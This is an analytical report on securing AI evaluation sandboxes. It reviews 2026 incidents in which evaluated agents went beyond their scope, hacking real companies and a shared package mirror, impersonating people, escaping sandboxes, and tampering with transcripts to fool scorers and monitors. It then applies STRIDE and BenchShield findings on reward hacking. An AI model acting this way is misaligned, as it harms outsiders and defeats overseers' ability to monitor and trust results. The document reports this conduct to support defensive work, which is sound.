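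Anthropic's replay experiments are harder to explain away. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Anthropic inserted stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with the plan about 45% of the time either way. Only a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

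Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after committing to the plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was near zero, although evidence of this had grown. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when promised that no operator would read the answer, and 13% of the time without that promise. Tools that try to read a model's internal state gave weak signs of unspoken doubt, which Anthropic treats as inconclusive.

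The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 said that its target was real, and its mistake was about whether it had permission. When Anthropic replayed the attack with extra evidence that the company was real, the model still interacted with the site in about two thirds of replays. A banner forbidding access cut that to 23%, and most of that was harmless reading. A note from the operator cut it to zero. The research model, whose decision to stop had reassured Anthropic in July, stopped in only 5.5% of replays from the same point.

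These experiments are limited because a replay begins with a history of misbehaviour, which may encourage more of it, and because Anthropic relied on other models to classify most of the answers. But the results still undercut the most reassuring part of the July account.

Anthropic found no single cause in training, but it now thinks that leaving out one set of exercises was a mistake that probably contributed. The exercises rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and another without them, and released the second, which staff had found much more usable.

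AISI has been more careful about its own case, saying it can't yet tell when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it thought it was in a fictional scenario. It calls the evidence so far "a mixed picture". When someone publicly challenged the agent's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. That suggests it knew it had done something wrong, though an agent that thought it was playing a game might do the same.

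Another reading is that the models took their instructions too literally. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) describes a gap between what people ask an AI to do and their unspoken assumptions about how it should do it. Schneier read AISI's prompt and concluded, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, that the models "didn't break any rules" but found loopholes in them, like a genie granting a wish. AISI agrees that it never told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people).

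This reading fits AISI's case fairly well and Anthropic's in part, since Anthropic's prompts set no scope. But when Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 who had authorised the attack on a real company, the model admitted every time that its actions were not permitted, so it could state the unspoken rule but had not applied it.

The genie reading fits OpenAI's case least well. METR reports that the instructions clearly limited agents to one intended vulnerability, and that many agents acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face was out of scope. One reasoned that it was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) states that the AI completed the task it was given, but METR found that many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running, probably before they had submitted anything.

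OpenAI describes "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", in which impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents coincided. That combination may have been rare, but OpenAI's review found that out-of-scope probing of infrastructure had already increased during one of the model's training runs, in which such probing sometimes earned a reward.

"Operational failure" and "misalignment" can both be right, because a configuration error explains why Claude could reach real companies, and biased or reckless reasoning explains why it attacked them. For the threat model, the best-supported motive is to get the task marked as solved, with little regard for who gets hurt. Neither Anthropic nor AISI found agents pursuing a larger aim. METR's agents did show a wish to help their "peers", but mainly to help them cheat on the same test.

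### Planning without settling the motive

CoSAI, like the Carnegie Mellon guide, classifies an agent as an insider because of its access, regardless of its intent. If knowing the agent's access is enough to plan a defense, defenders can leave the dispute about its intent to alignment researchers.

Containment doesn't require knowing the model's motive. A blocked connection stays blocked whether the agent is confused, reckless or hostile, and a credential that opens nothing valuable is useless in each case. Waiting for agreement on motive would also be impractical, because Anthropic needed weeks of experiments to revise its view of a handful of transcripts, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the results meant.

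During detection, a defender who assumes an honest mistake will believe the agent's explanation, as the newer monitor that missed the Mythos 5 incident in effect did. That monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left the actions. The defender can't simply discard the reasoning, though, because the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if the model hadn't written down that it had done harm.

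Motive also affects which easy-to-add controls are worth having. A clear statement of scope, a warning banner and a way to quit all worked on at least some of Anthropic's models, but they would do nothing against an agent that intended harm. They're worth adding as long as the environment's security doesn't depend on them.

An agent's motive also affects what needs protecting first. METR had an AI agent classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack in its busiest hour, and 97 of them showed interest in the scorer or its source code. (METR didn't check the classifications in detail.) At least a fifth of the agents in METR's data showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and in the cases METR saw, the aim was to deceive the automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. An agent that did want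 to hide from people could tamper with the same transcripts and would have a stronger reason to do it well. It therefore makes sense to rank assets by the motives agents have shown, but to protect transcripts against agents that also want to deceive people.

### Conditions that raise the risk

The clearest warning sign in OpenAI's data is a task that agents can't solve. The ExploitGym tasks that no model had solved make up 22% of the benchmark, but each was more than 40 times as likely as a solved task to come up on the message board. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended route. Both figures can be true because an agent can capture a correct flag by an unintended route.

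OpenAI also found that agents took part in the message board more often when it allowed them more reasoning effort, and some of its settings allowed far more than customers can buy. The effect of reasoning effort is hard to separate from that of task difficulty, because an agent with an easy task finishes and stops, while one with an impossible task uses up its budget and has longer to explore. Whichever factor matters more, the riskiest runs are long ones that make no progress.

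The other evaluators' cases mostly fit. At Anthropic, the research model looked elsewhere after the environment automatically shut down its target. Opus 4.6 had broken its target, and Opus 4.7 had spent about 1,800 actions failing to get what it needed from the intended one. The Mythos 5 case is less clear, because the package it published may have resembled an intended solution. At AISI, some prompts wrongly implied that the challenge had no solution within its scope, but agents also misbehaved in runs with the right instructions. Checking that tasks are solvable should therefore remove much of the pressure, but not all.

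Anthropic has since tested how its models behave under this pressure. It built a simulated capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. It then counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so 82% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so 31% of the time, and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so 33% of the time.

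An automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real tasks combine the same conditions, so these figures don't estimate how often the models would misbehave in an ordinary evaluation. The models were also correct when they said the environment was simulated, and the two newer ones did severe harm only in runs where they said so. Anthropic still regards their behaviour as a possible cause for concern. A defender should too, because the incident with Mythos 5 began with a model reasoning that a real system was fake.

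Rates also varied by scenario. In tasks that could be finished only by probing the edge of a simulated sandbox, Mythos 5 probed it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and weaker model, did so in 70%, so more capable models are not consistently more or less restrained.

No production model attacked the fake Hugging Face in a simplified copy of OpenAI's incident. But a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack, or earn rewards by unintended means, attacked it in 38% of runs. This suggests that evaluators could ask a developer before a test how much reward hacking occurred during training.

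### Where the comparison with a human insider fails

An evaluated model is in a similar position to a human insider. It starts inside the perimeter with working credentials, and its first steps look like part of its job. It can also find information that an outsider would have to guess, such as which internal services exist and what other users have left on them.

Deterrence affects models differently from human insiders. An employee may hold back for fear of dismissal or prison. The agents at OpenAI expected the scorer to disqualify cheats, but that expectation pushed them towards hiding their cheating. Some even ran experiments that were almost certain to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents.

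Organisations also rely on colleagues to report trouble. METR searched its roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to what was going on. It found between three and six, and none of them did so. Agents did sometimes restrain one another. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, and complied when another vetoed the plan as social engineering, but it had put the question to the message board and no person saw it.

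A human who wants to steal from an employer usually gets few attempts, and each one risks exposure. An agent can fail in thousands of runs without being deterred, and later agents can start from the notes it left. Ending an agent's run achieves little if those notes survive, as OpenAI learned from the keys left in its package mirror.

The defender's aims also differ. An employer can reduce the risk by hiring cautious people and limiting their tools. An evaluator who wants to measure the model's full capability can't do this, because a cautious agent would distort the measurement. Unlike an employer, though, the evaluator can return the model to the moment before the offence, change one line of what it had read, and see whether it does the same thing again.

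## Drawing the environment: assets, data flows and trust boundaries

An agent that starts inside the perimeter can use anything its credentials give it access to. The evaluator needs to know everything that access covers, and security teams usually work this out by drawing a diagram of the system.

### The notation

Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* defines the five kinds of element in a data-flow diagram. A process receives data and changes it or sends it on, as a web service does. A data store keeps data, permanently or temporarily. An external entity is anything outside your direct control, such as a user or another company's API. A data flow is the movement of data between any of these. A trust boundary marks where the level of trust changes as data passes.

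In a common style of drawing, a process is a rounded rectangle, a data store is a drum, an external entity is a plain rectangle and a flow is an arrow. A dashed box surrounds the parts that share a level of trust. The drawing is optional. Microsoft's *Visualize risk* presents the same information in a table, with a row for each flow and columns for the two elements it connects and the boundary it crosses. Two organisations can check a table line by line.

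The evaluated model is hard to classify. It runs on the evaluator's computers, so most engineers would draw it as a process, but nobody directly controls what it decides to do, which is the definition of an external entity. A workable compromise is to draw the sandbox as a process and put a trust boundary (a dashed box) around it, as if an untrusted outsider were typing the commands.

### An invented evaluation of 500 runs

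Suppose a laboratory wants to know how well its new model can break into computers. It hires a partner that has written 50 capture-the-flag tasks, and the model attempts each task ten times, for a total of 500 runs. The evaluation is invented, but all its components appear in published reports.

The runs take place on the partner's host, a group of servers that the partner owns and configures. For each run, the host starts an agent sandbox and a target machine with a flag on it. All 500 sandboxes get their software from one package mirror, using one shared login. The partner also holds the answer key and runs the scorer, a short program that compares the submitted flag with the key. The laboratory keeps the model, the transcript store and the monitor on its own servers. The monitor is a second model that reads transcripts and alerts staff.

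A harness can run outside the sandbox and send commands in, or run inside and call the model from there. In this example it runs inside, as it does in *FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark in which agents forecast events from replayed news. The sandbox therefore needs a connection to the model, which a model API proxy provides. The proxy adds the laboratory's API key to each request before forwarding the request, so the sandbox never holds the key.

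Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends much the same to outside testers. By default, the API keys should stay outside the environment, and the model's API should be the only outside connection. The invented evaluation does not meet the second recommendation because its mirror also connects to the public registries.

| From | To | What flows | Boundary crossed |
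|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sandbox | Target machine | Commands, with replies coming back | None, once the agent controls the target |
| Agent sandbox | Package mirror | Requests, with packages coming back | One run to a service shared by 500 |
| Package mirror | Public registries | Requests, with packages coming back | Partner's host to the internet |
| Package mirror | Target machine | Software for building the target | Shared service to one run |
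| Agent sandbox | Model API proxy | Tool replies, with the model's next request coming back | Agent's area to the partner's trusted area |
| Model API proxy | Laboratory's model servers | The same messages, plus the API key | Partner to laboratory |
| Model API proxy | Transcript store | A copy of every message | Partner to laboratory |
| Transcript store | Monitor | Transcripts | Text the agent wrote to the program judging it |
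| Task definition | Monitor | The scope of each task | Partner to laboratory |
| Agent sandbox | Scorer | The submitted flag | Agent's output to the scorer |
| Answer key | Scorer | The correct flag | None |
| Scorer | Laboratory | The verdict | Partner to laboratory |

Target machines also depend on content from the mirror, and an evaluator who assumes that only sandboxes use the mirror will miss this flow. In July, one of OpenAI's agents got the mirror to store the agent's own content under the name of a trusted benchmark image, in an attempt to get the target in its task to run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload did.

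A successful run ends with the agent in control of the target machine, even though the machine looks like the evaluator's property. The target therefore belongs in the same dashed box as the sandbox from the start, with the same limits on its connections.

A diagram of a single run also leaves out the other 499. Drawing two sandboxes is enough to show how runs could communicate, because both have an arrow to the same mirror. If one sandbox can write to the mirror, the other may be able to read what it wrote. Among 500 runs, 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs could communicate this way.

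For a check on completeness, an evaluator could use the definition in *AI Sandboxes* (2026), which describes a sandbox as a set of eight things:

*S* = (*U*, *E*, *B*, *C*, *M*, *I*, *A*, *R*)

"Sandbox" here covers more than the isolated machine where commands run. It includes the system under test, its environment, the boundary, the inputs that the tester controls, the monitors, the interventions, the artifacts (such as logs) and the assumptions about remaining risk. Of these, the table has no row for an intervention. The monitor can alert the laboratory's staff, but nothing flows back to the partner's host, so the staff would have to phone the partner to stop a run.

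### What there is to protect

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends starting with what a system is for, who interacts with it and what data it handles. An evaluation is meant to produce a measurement that people can rely on, so its assets include the reliability of that measurement as well as secrets.

The obvious assets include the model's weights, the internal systems of both organisations, and the credentials, which are the API key, the mirror's login and the partner's administrator accounts. The weights are on the laboratory's servers, and the sandbox can reach them only through API requests. One credential can give access to many others. On 19 July, agents that had taken over part of OpenAI's research cluster obtained access tokens for the service where the company kept cloud secrets and for its identity management service.

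An evaluator that protects only these assets can feel safer than it should. Anthropic says the evaluations in its July report ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. That separation held, but other companies were harmed.

An **answer key** is often more than a single file. In *FutureSim*, everything published after the simulated date is in effect the answer key, so *FutureSim* blocks web searches and shows the agent only articles dated up to that day. For a capture-the-flag task, the answer key includes published solutions and any public copy of the task.

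**The scorer** matters because whoever controls it controls the result. If the run is part of training, a model that fools the scorer is also trained to do so again. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library by testing inputs against a hidden original. The agent got into the environment where the original was stored, copied it into its submission and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour.

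**Transcripts** are the main evidence of what happened, and they may also contain working credentials and attack code. OpenAI's agents tried to alter their transcripts, but OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors saw.

**The validity of the result** can suffer without a break-in. *AI Sandboxes* gives a robotics example in which a missing calibration file makes an otherwise complete record of forces useless as evidence that contact with the robot is safe. Suppose the scorer in the invented evaluation reports 200 successes, a rate of 40%. If 40 of those agents found the flag in a leaked answer key, the true rate is 32%, and the laboratory may be basing its safeguards on the wrong number. The reported rate can also be too low if agents spend their budget looking for a leak and never attempt the task.

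**Outsiders who never agreed to take part** have the strongest claim to protection, but they are the most likely to be left out of the diagram because no data is supposed to reach them. AISI's agent sent messages and files to real people through a file-transfer service, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. It also left instructions where it thought other automated systems might pick them up. One remedy is to draw "everyone else" as an external entity with no arrows, so that someone has to explain any arrow added by a later change to the network.

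**Information about the evaluator** is the remaining asset that diagrams tend to omit, and AISI has tested how hard it is to protect.

### What OpenClaw learned about AISI

AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment run some months before AISI's own incident. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, into one of its sandboxes and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there. At first the sandbox had no outside network access, apart from internal proxies to language models.

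The agent worked out:

- AISI's name, from domain names in the network settings and security certificates
- the full name of an employee, from a username in the container's settings
- which cloud provider and hardware AISI was using
- how AISI routes and authenticates requests to models
- a timeline of some of AISI's research, from the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models

A single API call returned the model names, which shows why a diagram should record what a flow can carry as well as where it goes. The connection to the models was necessary, but probably no task needed a list of everything AISI had been training.

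AISI tried to harden the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding more inventive ways to recover the same information. At one point AISI added a proxy to hide its internal addresses and gave the agent dummy API keys. The agent bypassed the proxy and identified AISI from other services' certificates.

The experiment used one agent, which AISI had asked to look, so it shows what an agent could find but gives little evidence of how often one would look unprompted. But the incidents since then suggest that an agent stuck on a hard task does explore its surroundings. AISI worries that an agent could pass what it learns to an outside service, either because of a malicious instruction or through its own reasoning, and could use the same knowledge to find weak points.

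The other worry is that the result may be misleading, because a model that recognizes it is being evaluated may deliberately do badly to seem less capable, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenClaw concluded from how AISI had deployed it, and from its knowledge of AISI's work, that it was in a sandboxed evaluation.

*Evasive Intelligence* (2026) compares AI evaluation with malware analysis, where defenders run suspicious programs in a sandbox and some programs hide their malicious behavior if they detect it. Any tool that lets an agent inspect its surroundings can reveal signs of the evaluation environment. For instance, files may reveal parts of the harness, and a process list may reveal the monitoring software.

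AISI warns that removing every identifying detail may also fail, because an empty environment is itself a sign of a test. Real computers usually contain a history of use, traces of colleagues and some clutter. *Evasive Intelligence* instead recommends making interfaces more like those in real use, with approvals or dummy back ends for irreversible actions.

However, a more convincing fake company is also harder for the model to distinguish from a real one. Anthropic points out that security exercises commonly include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence to a model that it has left the exercise.

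It seems more useful to treat keeping internal details from the agent and hiding the fact of the test as separate goals, though hardening tends to mix them up. Removing an employee's name, the internal routes and the list of models is worthwhile even if it succeeds only partly, because each item removed is one fewer that can leak. Hiding the fact of the test is mostly pointless for a capture-the-flag task, since the prompt has usually announced an exercise already. It matters much more in a test of how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

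### Boundaries that diagrams leave out

Runs are separate only if they share nothing that an agent can write to, but evaluators tend to draw a box around each sandbox and assume the runs are separate. When OpenAI's responders cleaned up the mirror on 20 July, they disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI had withdrawn the shared login two weeks earlier, but the runs still shared the service.

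*FutureSim* draws this boundary more strictly. Each agent can write only to its own workspace and cannot see the directories of other runs, the dataset or the environment's code. *Claw-Eval* (2026), another benchmark for agents, starts each run in a fresh container and resets the logs of its simulated services between runs. For the invented evaluation, a comparable step would be a mirror that sandboxes can read but not write to, with a separate login for each run so that staff can tell which run made a request. None of these steps would have helped AISI, because its agents found each other's notes on GitHub, a shared service AISI did not run.

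Another neglected boundary lies between the agent's output and the scorer. A submission may be a program, or a file that runs code when the scorer opens it, even if it looks like inert data. OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to put malicious code into the evaluator's container. The scorer in the invented evaluation only compares two short strings, but a scorer that must run the agent's software needs a separate environment for it. *Claw-Eval* keeps the grading material, reference answers and checking tools out of the agent's container while the agent is working, so the agent can't read or change them there.

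The adversary wrote much of the transcript that passes to the monitor. A monitor that reads only the agent's account of its actions therefore depends on the agent's honesty. *Claw-Eval* reduces this dependence by having each simulated service, such as an email gateway, keep its own log, outside the sandbox, of every request it receives. The partner in the invented evaluation could do the same with the mirror, whose log would show what each run requested.

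The monitor also needs the scope of the exercise, meaning what the agent is allowed to do. Without it, the monitor can't distinguish an attack on the assigned target from an attack on anything else. Anthropic now asks evaluators to give their monitors this scope, which is why the table has a row from the task definition to the monitor.

The boundary between laboratory and partner failed at Irregular. Anthropic wrote the prompt that described the network, and Irregular configured the network. Each organisation could have drawn its own half of the diagram correctly and still missed the contradiction between the prompt and the network, because nobody had checked Anthropic's description against Irregular's configuration.

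Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the sandbox's configuration before each evaluation. It also wants prompts to give instructions about the network ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about it ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies even if the sandbox is misconfigured.

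Four of the twelve flows in the table cross from the partner to the laboratory. For each one, the two organisations could write down who controls the connection, who tests it and who gets the alert if it behaves unexpectedly. This is tedious, but a misunderstanding about one connection led to break-ins at three organisations.

### Deciding which parts to trust

After drawing the boundaries, the evaluator must decide which side of each one to rely on. The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the system to be secure. Anything outside it can fail or turn hostile without compromising security. A small base is better because people can check it more thoroughly and an attacker has less to attack.

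*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from several universities and companies including Google and Nvidia, applies this idea to AI agents. It treats the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The trusted base contains the host's operating system, the sandbox mechanisms, the security policy and a reference monitor, which permits or refuses each action under the policy before it happens. No request may bypass this check, a principle known as complete mediation. The monitor in the invented evaluation differs because it reads about actions after they happen.

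The researchers mainly analyse attacks by outsiders, but they want the same rules to hold whatever causes a forbidden action. They also treat the model as a possible attacker of the trusted base, so any part of the base that the model can reach has to withstand deliberate abuse.

That requirement puts the package mirror in the trusted base, even if nobody meant to include it and most people would call it a convenience. In the invented evaluation, the mirror connects to every sandbox and to the internet, so the isolation of all 500 runs depends on it. The partner can defend it as part of the trusted base or change the design so that less depends on it. OpenAI eventually removed its mirror from the research environment.

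*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) makes this division specifically for benchmarks. Its adversary is the evaluated agent and any untrusted code the agent calls. The trusted parts are the evaluation host, including its operating system and container software, and a set of reusable components that check a task's configuration, record evidence, isolate the scorer and issue a verdict. The agent, its workspace and any code supplied with the task that runs outside the scorer's boundary are untrusted.

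BenchShield trusts the scorer only within its own boundary, and only on inputs the system has checked. It also uses AI models as auditors for questions that need interpretation, but leaves them out of the trusted base. An auditor can flag a run but cannot change the record of what happened.

Trusting the host is a reasonable assumption, but it can fail. Two of OpenAI's agents took control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox. If BenchShield's components had been on that machine, their evidence would have been of little use. An evaluator testing a model that capable would want to keep the record and the scorer on separate hardware.

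### What BenchShield found

BenchShield checks seven properties over the course of a run, from setup to final score. The right-hand column applies them to the invented evaluation.

| Property | In the capture-the-flag evaluation |
|---|---|
| I1: Observation | The agent can't see the answer key |
| I2: Authority | The agent can't change the scorer or its files |
| I3: Handoff | Only the submitted flag reaches the scorer |
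| I4: Reward provenance | The reported score comes from the scorer, and from nowhere the agent can write |
| I5: Failure handling | A crash or timeout in the scorer never counts as a success |
| I6: Release and reset | Nothing protected or left over from one run reaches another |
| I7: Semantic adequacy | A correct flag means that the agent broke into the target |

The system can check I1 to I6 from records of files, permissions and events, but I7 needs judgement. In one benchmark task, agents had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer. One agent built a method from the data supplied, while another found the hidden answers in a public repository and derived its submission from them. Both got full marks, and the only problem with the second agent's file was its source.

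To see how agents cheat in practice, Zheng and colleagues collected more than 31,000 public runs from three benchmarks and had people examine 456 of them closely. They found reward hacking in 314, or 69%. Some of the 456 runs came from deliberate attempts to elicit cheating, so this figure doesn't estimate how often agents cheat in general. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run and the median first success at 76%, usually after a stretch of honest work. An evaluator who inspects only the starting state or the final answer would miss most of this activity.

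BenchShield first checks a task's files for routes an agent could use to cheat, before any agent runs. Over five attempts, it found 77% to 100% of the complete routes that people had identified, depending on the benchmark. BenchJack, an earlier scanner that looks for a fixed list of patterns, found 23% to 94%. A single BenchShield attempt found 66% to 95% on average. BenchShield was better at finding the general kind of weakness than at naming the exact channel, which it did for 43% to 78% of the links in those routes.

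Because honest agents also attempt flawed tasks, BenchShield then checks whether each run exploited a flaw. In a test on 144 cases, it reached a verdict in 126 and was right in 121, which gives the reported accuracy of 96%. Counting the 18 abstentions as failures lowers this to 84%. The agent had cheated in 60 of the cases. BenchShield labeled none of these clean, but it labeled two as flawed tasks that the agent had not exploited. It also wrongly flagged three honest runs as cheating.

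A detector given only the task, the transcript and the outcome was right 36% of the time. The researchers chose tasks in which the verdict depends on evidence from the run, so such a detector should do better on easier cases. But a transcript doesn't show which files reached the scorer or where the reported score came from, and a better detector can't recover facts that nobody recorded. This is a strong argument for logging at the boundaries in the diagram. The full check costs $5 to $10 per case, or $2,500 to $5,000 for 500 runs. The part that uses no AI auditors takes under two minutes.

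The researchers also estimated how much cheating simple isolation would prevent. Running the scorer in a separate environment that accepts only the declared submission would have closed the routes in 82% to 95% of the tasks with weaknesses of types I1 to I4. Hiding the scorer's files until they are needed would have achieved most of the benefit for I1 alone. Giving the agent an account without special privileges would have removed about half the exposure for I1 and I2. The estimates are based on recorded cheating, and an agent that found one route closed might have looked for another.

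No form of isolation helped with I5 or I7, because a scorer that counts its own crash as a pass or accepts a copied answer will do the same on another machine.

Blocking the network removed only 2% of the exposure because most of the cheating in these benchmarks was local, with the agent reading or changing something already within its reach. The small reduction looks odd after the incidents of 2026, but the researchers were measuring threats to the score. A network block mainly protects outsiders, and harm to them doesn't affect the score.

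## Applying STRIDE to each part of the environment

Once a diagram shows what an agent can reach, the next step is to work out what could go wrong at each point. Shostack (2007) recalls in *STRIDE chart* that Microsoft used to ask its developers to brainstorm, and that they did much better with some structure. Each of the six STRIDE categories corresponds to a property that a secure system should have.

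| Category | Property it violates | Meaning | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Impersonating someone or something else | Processes, outside parties |
| Tampering | Integrity | Modifying data or code | Processes, stores, flows |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Claiming not to have done something | Processes, outside parties, stores that hold logs |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone with no right to see it | Processes, stores, flows |
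| Denial of service | Availability | Denying or degrading service to users | Processes, stores, flows |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining capabilities without proper authorisation | Processes |

Repudiation is the least familiar of these. It covers any case in which the evaluator can't establish afterwards who did what, even if the model never explicitly denies anything. In a teaching handout from Rose-Hulman, a US engineering college, the designer's question is "what evidence do you have?"

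### Going through the diagram

The right-hand column came out of some trial and error. Teams at Microsoft first looked for a spoofing threat, a tampering threat and so on against every component in the diagram, and found this too haphazard. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* explains that they then noticed some categories make sense only for some kinds of element. A data store only holds data, so it has no privileges for anyone to elevate. Someone can read, alter or block a flow, but a flow can't impersonate anybody. A process runs code and can suffer all six. An outside party could be anything, including a person, so the remaining questions are whether someone could impersonate it and whether it could deny what it did.

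In STRIDE-per-element, a team goes through the elements one at a time and considers every threat category that applies to that type of element. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* points out that an element is still exposed to a threat even if the team decides it doesn't care about that threat.

Accounts of the method differ on whether repudiation applies to data stores. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues leave it out in *Threat Modeling*. The Rose-Hulman handout, which reproduces a table from Shostack's 2014 textbook, has a question mark in that cell. Microsoft includes it because logs are the usual defence against repudiation, so an attacker who wants to deny an action has a reason to attack the log. An evaluator should include it too, at least for the transcript store.

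The invented capture-the-flag evaluation has seven processes: the agent sandbox, the target machine, the package mirror, the model API proxy, the model servers, the monitor and the scorer. It has three stores (transcripts, task definitions and the answer key), twelve flows and three outside parties (the public registries, the laboratory staff who receive the verdict, and everyone else). Counting repudiation for the transcript store only, the team has this many questions to answer:

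7 × 6 + 3 × 3 + 1 + 12 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 94

Hernan and colleagues suggest dividing such questions among specialists and putting the most effort into flows that cross a trust boundary, as ten of the twelve do here. They would still give some attention to the other two, which a strict theorist would skip because you trust both ends of a flow inside a boundary. The boundary may rest on a wrong assumption about which machine something runs on.

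### The evaluation worked through

The 2026 incidents include at least one published case for every STRIDE category. This table shows which parts of the invented evaluation each case would have affected, along with a control that the real system's owner named.

| Element | Category | Reported case | Control the owner named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | Spoofing | An agent at AISI invented identities to press a maintainer into approving its code | Fine-grained network controls, with internet access only where someone has justified it |
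| Flow from sandbox to scorer | Tampering | Agents at OpenAI tried to alter their outputs and message logs to mislead the automated scorer | Monitors that check reasoning and actions for deception and cheating |
| Flow from mirror to target machine | Tampering | An agent at OpenAI got the mirror to store its own content under a trusted name | Isolating, restricting or replacing supporting services |
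| Agent sandbox | Repudiation | When someone challenged its code, an agent at AISI edited its earlier activity to look harmless | Monitoring that watches the evaluation as it runs |
| Package mirror | Repudiation | Many workloads at OpenAI used one login, so the login couldn't identify a run | Removing the shared login from new workloads |
| Model API proxy | Information disclosure | OpenClaw worked out AISI's name and an employee's | A proxy with dummy keys, which the agent bypassed |
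| Package mirror | Denial of service | Heavy agent activity made OpenAI's mirror unavailable on 4 July | A rebuilt mirror that accepted fewer types of request |
| Package mirror | Elevation of privilege | Agents at OpenAI gained administrator rights | Blocking the vulnerable functions, and later removing the mirror |
| Agent sandbox | Elevation of privilege | Two agents at OpenAI took control of the machine hosting their sandbox | Virtual-machine sandboxes with two separate layers of network isolation |

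The package mirror appears more often than any other component. Agents impersonated its administrators (spoofing), and later agents read key material that earlier ones had left there (information disclosure). With these two, a single shared service has a reported case in all six STRIDE categories. An evaluator with time to examine only one component thoroughly should probably choose one that every run connects to.

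Some cases fit more than one category. Content stored under a trusted name could count as spoofing as well as tampering, and the July agents often used one kind of threat to reach another. Hernan and colleagues found the same ambiguity in an example where an attacker deletes a name from a list of salespeople, and they advise, "Don't get too hung up over the terminology." The categories are meant to help find threats, so the exact category matters little once a threat is on the list.

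The STRIDE categories also help with choosing controls, though less reliably than in ordinary software. Normally a team identifies the security property a threat violates and strengthens it, so a spoofing threat calls for better authentication. AISI can't do this for its spoofing case because GitHub controls its own identity checks. AISI can only limit the agent's access to the people it might deceive, so the controls in that row apply to the network even though the threat concerns identity.

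Denial of service deserves attention even when the sandbox is disposable and evaluators can rerun failed tests, because an unexplained loss of service may be the first visible sign of a threat in one of the other five STRIDE categories. The outage of 4 July, for example, led OpenAI's responders to discover the agents' takeover of the mirror.

### A STRIDE audit of an agent's own code

In the invented evaluation, the harness runs inside the sandbox, and the diagram shows the whole sandbox as one process, which obscures how much software it contains. The code around a model has to build the prompt, interpret the reply, choose a tool, run it, store the result and check permissions, and each step can have its own faults.

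*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used STRIDE to look for such faults in OpenClaw, the open-source agent that AISI had put in its sandbox. The paper calls this surrounding code the agent's runtime and argues for auditing it separately because the whole can be unsafe even when every component is sound. For example, a permission check is useless if the runtime performs it after the action.

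They drew a data-flow diagram of the runtime and found three trust boundaries that mattered most:

- where the user's input enters the agent's core
- where the core hands work to tools and skills (add-on instructions and code)
- where the agent contacts outside resources over the network

At each boundary, the threat modelers asked what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows, and which component handles the transition. An auditor can use the last answer to find the code to read.

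The researchers kept four of the six STRIDE categories. They dropped denial of service because resource exhaustion shows up when a program runs, and they were reading source code. They still kept known flaws of this type that were visible in the code, such as a missing size limit. They dropped repudiation because it concerns the integrity of audit logs, which they considered separate from the weaknesses they were looking for. They split tampering in two because untrusted text that gets into a prompt and untrusted data that steers a tool involve different code and need different checks. This left five classes of weakness: prompt handling, tool and skill execution, permission and isolation, network communication, and authentication and authorisation.

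Zhang and colleagues then wrote rules for Semgrep and CodeQL, two existing programs that scan source code for flaws. They collected 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw, each with the code as it stood before the fix. They wrote the rules from the 229 published before April 2026 and tested them once on the 217 that came later.

| | Standard rules | With the added rules |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, share of later flaws found | 21.7% | 66.8% |
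| CodeQL, share of later flaws found | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The improvement is large, and the rules did about as well on the later advisories as on those they came from, so the researchers had not merely memorised old bugs. But the scoring was generous, because a scanner got credit for finding a flaw if it flagged anything in a file that the fix had changed.

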